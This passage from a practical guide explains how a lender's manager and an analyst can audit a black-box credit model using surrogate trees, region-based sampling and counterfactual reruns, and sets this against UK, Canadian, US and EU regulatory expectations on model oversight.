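2. The manager obtains query access and a full list of inputs from the model's owner, and the analyst collects representative applications.
3. The analyst fits several surrogates.
4. The analyst reports how closely each one follows the model, overall and by region.
5. The manager and the analyst choose regions to examine.
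6. The manager judges individual cases, while the analyst runs the original model on altered copies of them.
7. The analyst records the findings, and the manager checks the record.
8. The manager approves the model, restricts its use or refers it to a specialist.

### Questions before charts

The manager should write the list before seeing any surrogate, because people readily find reasons for whatever a chart shows them. The lender's manager might decide that the model must not:

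- approve self-employed people at a rate more than 10 points below everyone else's, unless repayment records justify the gap
- use the applicant's postcode
- turn an approval into a rejection because the applicant earns more

The analyst can test all of these without a surrogate. The list of inputs shows whether the model receives the postcode. To test the effect of income, the analyst raises it in a copy of each record and counts the approvals that become rejections. To measure the gap, the analyst counts the model's own decisions. The model approved 350 of the 500 self-employed applicants (70%) and 8,650 of the other 9,500 (91%), a gap of 21 points.

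So the manager already has something to explain. The surrogates and inspected cases can help find its cause, and may reveal faults that nobody thought to list.

### Access and data

The manager should ask for query access to the model before signing the contract, while the lender can still refuse the deal. If the analyst had only a log of past decisions, they couldn't change an applicant's details and see how the model's decision changes.

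The applications should resemble those the model will receive. A file of existing customers would leave out everyone the lender has turned down, who may be the people the model treats worst. The applications the analyst holds back to measure fidelity can also supply the cases for inspection.

The manager can't use repayment records to check whether a rejection was wrong, because the lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The manager has to judge rejections from the application itself, which is one reason the audit needs someone who knows the lending business.

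### Several surrogates, reported by region

The analyst might fit one tree with all the features, another without the feature at the top of the first tree, and an additive surrogate with a few pairs of features. The manager should see the results for all three.

The only possible answers are "approve" and "reject", so if two trees give different answers for an applicant, exactly one of them disagrees with the model. Suppose both trees match the model on 92% of applicants but differ on 6%, or 600 people. Those 600 are a good place to look for a region that neither tree describes well.

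The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, recommends R² as a measure of how well a surrogate approximates the original model. The ICO also warns in *Annexe 3* that surrogates often miss complicated interactions between features. The manager can't tell from one overall R² which applicants those interactions affect, so the analyst should report the surrogate's fit separately for each region, with the number of test cases and the score that a rule approving everybody would get there.

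### Choosing regions

The manager can't examine every group. There are four good reasons to pick one.

A wrong decision harms some applicants far more than others. Someone refused a loan for a sofa can wait, but someone who can't refinance a loan secured on their home might lose the home. The manager should examine cases from groups at risk of serious harm, even if the surrogate closely matches the model for those groups.

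The tree has low fidelity where it often disagrees with the model, so the manager can't rely on it there to learn what the model does. The self-employed applicants are an obvious group to examine for this reason.

Suppose the surrogate tree approves people with more than six credit cards, and the manager expected the opposite. The analyst should first count how many of these people the model itself approves, because the tree's rule may not match the model's behavior. If the model approves nearly all of them, the manager should look at some of their applications.

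If only 40 of the 10,000 applicants moved to the country in the past year, the model's training data probably included few people like them. A small surrogate tree is unlikely to have a separate leaf for them, and a random sample of 60 applicants has a 79% chance of including none of them. The manager can read all 40 applications instead.

A group that qualifies for more than one reason should usually come first. The lender's plan might look like this:

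| Group | Applicants | Tree's agreement | Reason to examine it | Cases to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 500 | 60% | Low fidelity and a large approval gap | 30 |
| Replacing a loan secured on their home | 800 | 94% | A wrong rejection could cost them the home | 30 |
| More than six credit cards | 700 | 96% | Surprising rule | 30 |
| Moved to the country in the past year | 40 | 70% | Small numbers | 40 |
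| Everyone | 10,000 | 92% | Faults that nobody expects | 60 |

Reading these 190 cases would take about 32 hours at ten minutes each. The analyst should write each group's definition as a rule before anyone reads a case, and not change it afterwards. Otherwise the manager might redraw a group around the first few odd decisions, which would make the group's fault rate look higher than it is.

### How many cases to inspect

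Suppose the lender's model has a fault that nobody listed. The form asks how many months the applicant has been in their current job. Fifty self-employed applicants left this blank, and the lender's system stored each blank as a zero. The model treated one of them, a woman who had run a shop for ten years, as if she had just started work, and it rejected all fifty.

The fault affects 10% of decisions in a region that holds 5% of applicants. If a share p of the decisions in a group are faulty and the manager inspects n random cases from that group, the chance of seeing at least one faulty decision is

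1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The probability that a sample of 30 self-employed applicants includes at least one decision with the fault is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. Only 0.5% of decisions among all 10,000 applicants have the fault, so for 30 cases drawn from everyone, the probability would be 1 − 0.995³⁰, or 14%. The manager would have to read about 630 such cases for a 96% chance of finding one with the fault.

| Where the 30 cases come from | Share with the fault | Chance of seeing it |
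|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.5% | 14% |
| All rejected applicants | 5% | 79% |
| Self-employed applicants | 10% | 96% |
| Rejected self-employed applicants | 33% | over 99.9% |

If wrongful rejections are the main worry, the manager can save a lot of time by sampling only rejected applicants. Checking ten of the 150 rejected self-employed people would give a 98% chance of finding the fault. But the manager would miss any loans that the model approved for people who can't afford them.

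A random sample with no faults only puts an upper limit on the fault rate. If 5% of decisions were faulty, a sample of 60 would contain no faults about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ is 4.6%). So after 60 clean cases, the manager can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 5%. For n clean cases, this limit is roughly 3/n. At the lender, 5% of decisions would be 500 people, so 60 clean cases drawn from all decisions are fairly weak evidence that the model is sound.

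These figures assume that the manager recognises every fault they see, but in experiments reviewers often missed faults. If the manager recognises only half of the faulty decisions, the chance of finding the fault in 30 self-employed cases falls from 96% to 79%. Finding no faults in 60 cases would then be consistent with a fault rate of up to almost 10%, instead of 5%.

### Why disagreements are not enough

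A manager who reads only the cases on which the surrogate and the model disagree will miss the mistakes they share. In the lender's case, the tree has learned from the model's decisions to reject anyone with less than three months in their job, so it rejects the same 50 self-employed people. None of them would appear among the 800 disagreements. The manager would also have no reason to question the rule itself, because it looks sensible.

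A manager who inspects only the cases where the surrogate and the model disagree will miss any mistakes the surrogate copies. The more closely the surrogate matches the model, the more mistakes the manager will miss. If the surrogate were a perfect copy, there would be no disagreements to inspect, however bad the model was.

The disagreements are still worth checking as a test of the surrogate tree, because they show where it misdescribes the model. To test the model itself, the manager needs cases drawn at random from each region, whether or not the tree's predictions match the model's.

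The manager also needs the random sample from everyone, because the chosen regions reflect only what the manager and the analyst thought of. Suppose the model misreads one common type of pay slip, and this spoils 5% of decisions in every group. No region would stand out, but 60 random cases would have a 95% chance of including at least one such decision.

To estimate the fault rate for all decisions, the analyst should weight each region's fault rate by its share of applicants. If the manager finds three faults in the 190 inspected cases, all among the 30 self-employed applicants, the rate in that region is 10%. Self-employed people make up 5% of applicants, so if the fault occurs only in that region, the estimate for all decisions is 0.05 × 10%, or 0.5%. Dividing the three faults by 190 would give 1.6%, which is too high because self-employed people make up 16% of the inspected cases.

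### Judging a case

The analyst should draw the cases with a random number generator rather than let the supplier pick them. For each case, the manager reads the application without seeing the model's decision and writes down what the lender ought to do. The analyst then reveals the model's decision. If the two differ, the manager looks for a detail in the application that might explain the difference, and the analyst changes that detail and runs the model again.

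The manager should see the applicant's documents as well as the row of numbers that the model received. In the row, the shop owner has zero months in her job, so rejecting her looks reasonable, but her accounts show ten years of steady income. A manager who read only the rows would miss the fault in all 50 cases.

The analyst can estimate how often the manager recognises a fault by planting faults among the cases. For example, the analyst could take ten applications, replace the model's decision on each with a plainly wrong one, and mix them in with the others. If the manager catches six, the estimated recognition rate is 60%. With ten planted cases, the true rate could be from about 26% to 88%, and real faults may be harder to spot than planted ones.

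Suppose the manager finds three self-employed people whom the model rejected despite years of steady income. Three out of 30 is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 27%. That range is wide, but the analyst can now search for the cause directly. All three records have a zero for months in the job. The analyst finds the other 47 self-employed applicants with a zero, replaces each zero with the applicant's actual time in business, and runs the model on all 50, and it approves every one.

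With those approvals, the model would accept 400 of the 500 self-employed applicants, or 80%, and the gap would shrink from 21 points to 11. This is still above the manager's limit of 10, so the blank field accounts for only part of the gap.

### Recording the findings and deciding

The manager has three options and may need more than one. The lender can correct how its system stores blank fields. Until it has made and tested that correction, it can restrict the model to employed applicants and let staff decide the other 5%. It can also ask a specialist to assess whether the remaining gap is justified, perhaps by comparing the repayment records of self-employed and employed borrowers with similar finances.

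After a correction, the manager should inspect a fresh sample. Reusing the old cases would show only that somebody had fixed those cases.

A manager should also refer the model to a specialist if the owner refuses query access, if no surrogate does much better than a rule that approves everybody, or if the model's decisions may be illegal. Nobody should approve a model just because the audit budget has run out.

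Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, sets out rules for managing models in *Guideline E-23*. The guideline separates the reviewer, who examines a model's design and performance, from the approver, who decides whether the institution may use it. In those terms, the lender's manager is mainly the approver, and the analyst does much of the reviewer's work. OSFI lets an institution approve a model with known weaknesses if it has measures to compensate for them, or if those responsible can justify using the model anyway.

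The record should therefore list the weaknesses as well as the verdict. For each model that carries a significant risk, OSFI expects the institution to keep a record of:

- the approved uses and the known limitations
- the sources of the data
- who reviewed the model and who approved it
- the dates of the latest review and the next one

The lender's analyst should also record the manager's original questions, every surrogate fitted, the rule that defines each region, and the number of cases inspected and faults found. Listing the regions the manager considered but didn't examine also helps, because the next reviewer can start with those. OSFI expects a new review at regular intervals, and also when an institution changes the model, when the model's data change significantly or when its performance falls below the agreed level.

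### What financial supervisors ask for

No supervisor discussed here prescribes the eight steps above, but several of their expectations bear on them.

On 17 April 2026, three US banking regulators (the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) issued guidance to replace the 2011 guidance that banks knew as SR 11-7, as a letter from the Federal Reserve confirms. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, allows that interpretability measures, or comparisons with other models, may be a more practical way to assess some models than evaluating their theory. A surrogate is one such interpretability measure, though the guidance doesn't mention surrogates.

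The regulators also call for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. The lender's manager has the standing but not the expertise, so a manager working alone with a surrogate would not meet this standard. The analyst can supply the expertise, but is independent only if they don't report to the model's developers. Under the guidance, business managers may still question a model's methods and assumptions, especially when its results are unexpected.

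Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance replaced SR 11-7. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models at the same time.

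It does not cover generative AI or AI agents, because the regulators consider them new and fast-changing. Banks have to choose their own controls for these systems. The OCC said in April that the regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use AI.

Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, has taken the opposite approach. When firms asked how its expectations would differ for generative AI, it replied that its principles don't vary with the type of algorithm. Its *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers insurers as well as banks, so a language model that reads accident claims could fall under it. Reviewers must be independent of the developers, and their work may include judging whether people can explain the model well enough for its intended use.

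OSFI also made no exception for vendors who won't share documentation. When firms asked about this, it answered that each institution has to make sure it gets what it needs. US regulators accept that a bank may never see a vendor's code or data, but still expect it to understand the product's design and check its results. Being able to query the model would help a bank do both.

### What the UK data regulator advises

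The ICO would have the lender first ask whether it needs a black box. In *Task 3*, the ICO tells organisations that process data about people's circumstances or behaviour to favour a readable model and avoid black boxes, because of the risk of discrimination. It cites credit as an example of a field whose standards largely require transparent systems.

An organisation that still chooses a black box should record why, check that its explanation tools suit the purpose, and combine several of them, including counterfactuals for individual cases. The ICO also wants organisations to tell staff and the people affected that these tools don't give a full picture of the model. For the lender, this means showing the 60% agreement for self-employed applicants beside the tree, where staff who use the tree will see it.

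### What a rejected applicant can ask for

A surrogate that is good enough for an audit may not be adequate for explaining a decision to an applicant. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in Case C-203/22 on what people can demand under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) when a company makes a significant decision about them purely by automated means. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

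The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies this, because an ordinary person couldn't follow it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

The judges didn't discuss surrogates, but the words "actually applied" are a problem for any explanation taken from one. If the lender's tree rejects an applicant because they haven't been in their job long, while the model rejects them because of high debt, a letter based on the tree describes a procedure that nobody applied. The lender should instead change the applicant's details, run the original model again and report what happened.

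A similar problem seems to have occurred in the case itself. According to the Austrian court, the information Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer showed a very good credit standing, although she had actually been assessed as not creditworthy. The Court of Justice held that the company had to explain such a difference if the Austrian court confirmed it.

A company can't refuse all explanation by claiming trade secrets. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union about its ruling, explains that the company must give the information it claims is secret to the authority or court concerned, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

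### The EU's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include AI for credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. The law's current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design such systems so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
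- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of the tools available
- disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system

The organisation that uses the system also has a duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A lender that gave its manager a surrogate tree but no analyst would probably struggle to show that it had met this duty.

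These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that adopts its model in early 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could avoid the oversight duties indefinitely, though the GDPR would still apply to its automated decisions.

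The duty concerning automation bias is also weaker than it sounds. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that providers have to enable people to be aware of the bias. A warning on the screen might do that without helping anyone catch more wrong decisions. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many wrong decisions an overseer should catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how to check compliance. Planted cases would give a lender at least one measurement to show a regulator.

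### Regulators' doubts about a human in the loop

Many organisations respond to concerns about a model by having an employee confirm each decision, known as having a human in the loop. Some regulators doubt that this achieves much. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, thought it more important that someone remains accountable overall.

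In March 2026 the ICO reported on its discussions with more than 30 employers about automated recruitment tools. It found that employers often rely on these tools alone, without effective human oversight, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Two months later, the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) noted evidence that organisations were inconsistent in how they meaningfully involved people in automated decisions.

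These doubts are a reason for the lender to spend the manager's time on the audit. Confirming 10,000 decisions at one minute each would take 167 hours, about five times as long as inspecting the 190 cases. A minute also isn't enough to compare an applicant's accounts with the row of numbers. The audit also leaves a named manager accountable for the approval. The lender would still need staff who can reconsider individual decisions, because the GDPR gives people the right to contest a fully automated decision that significantly affects them.
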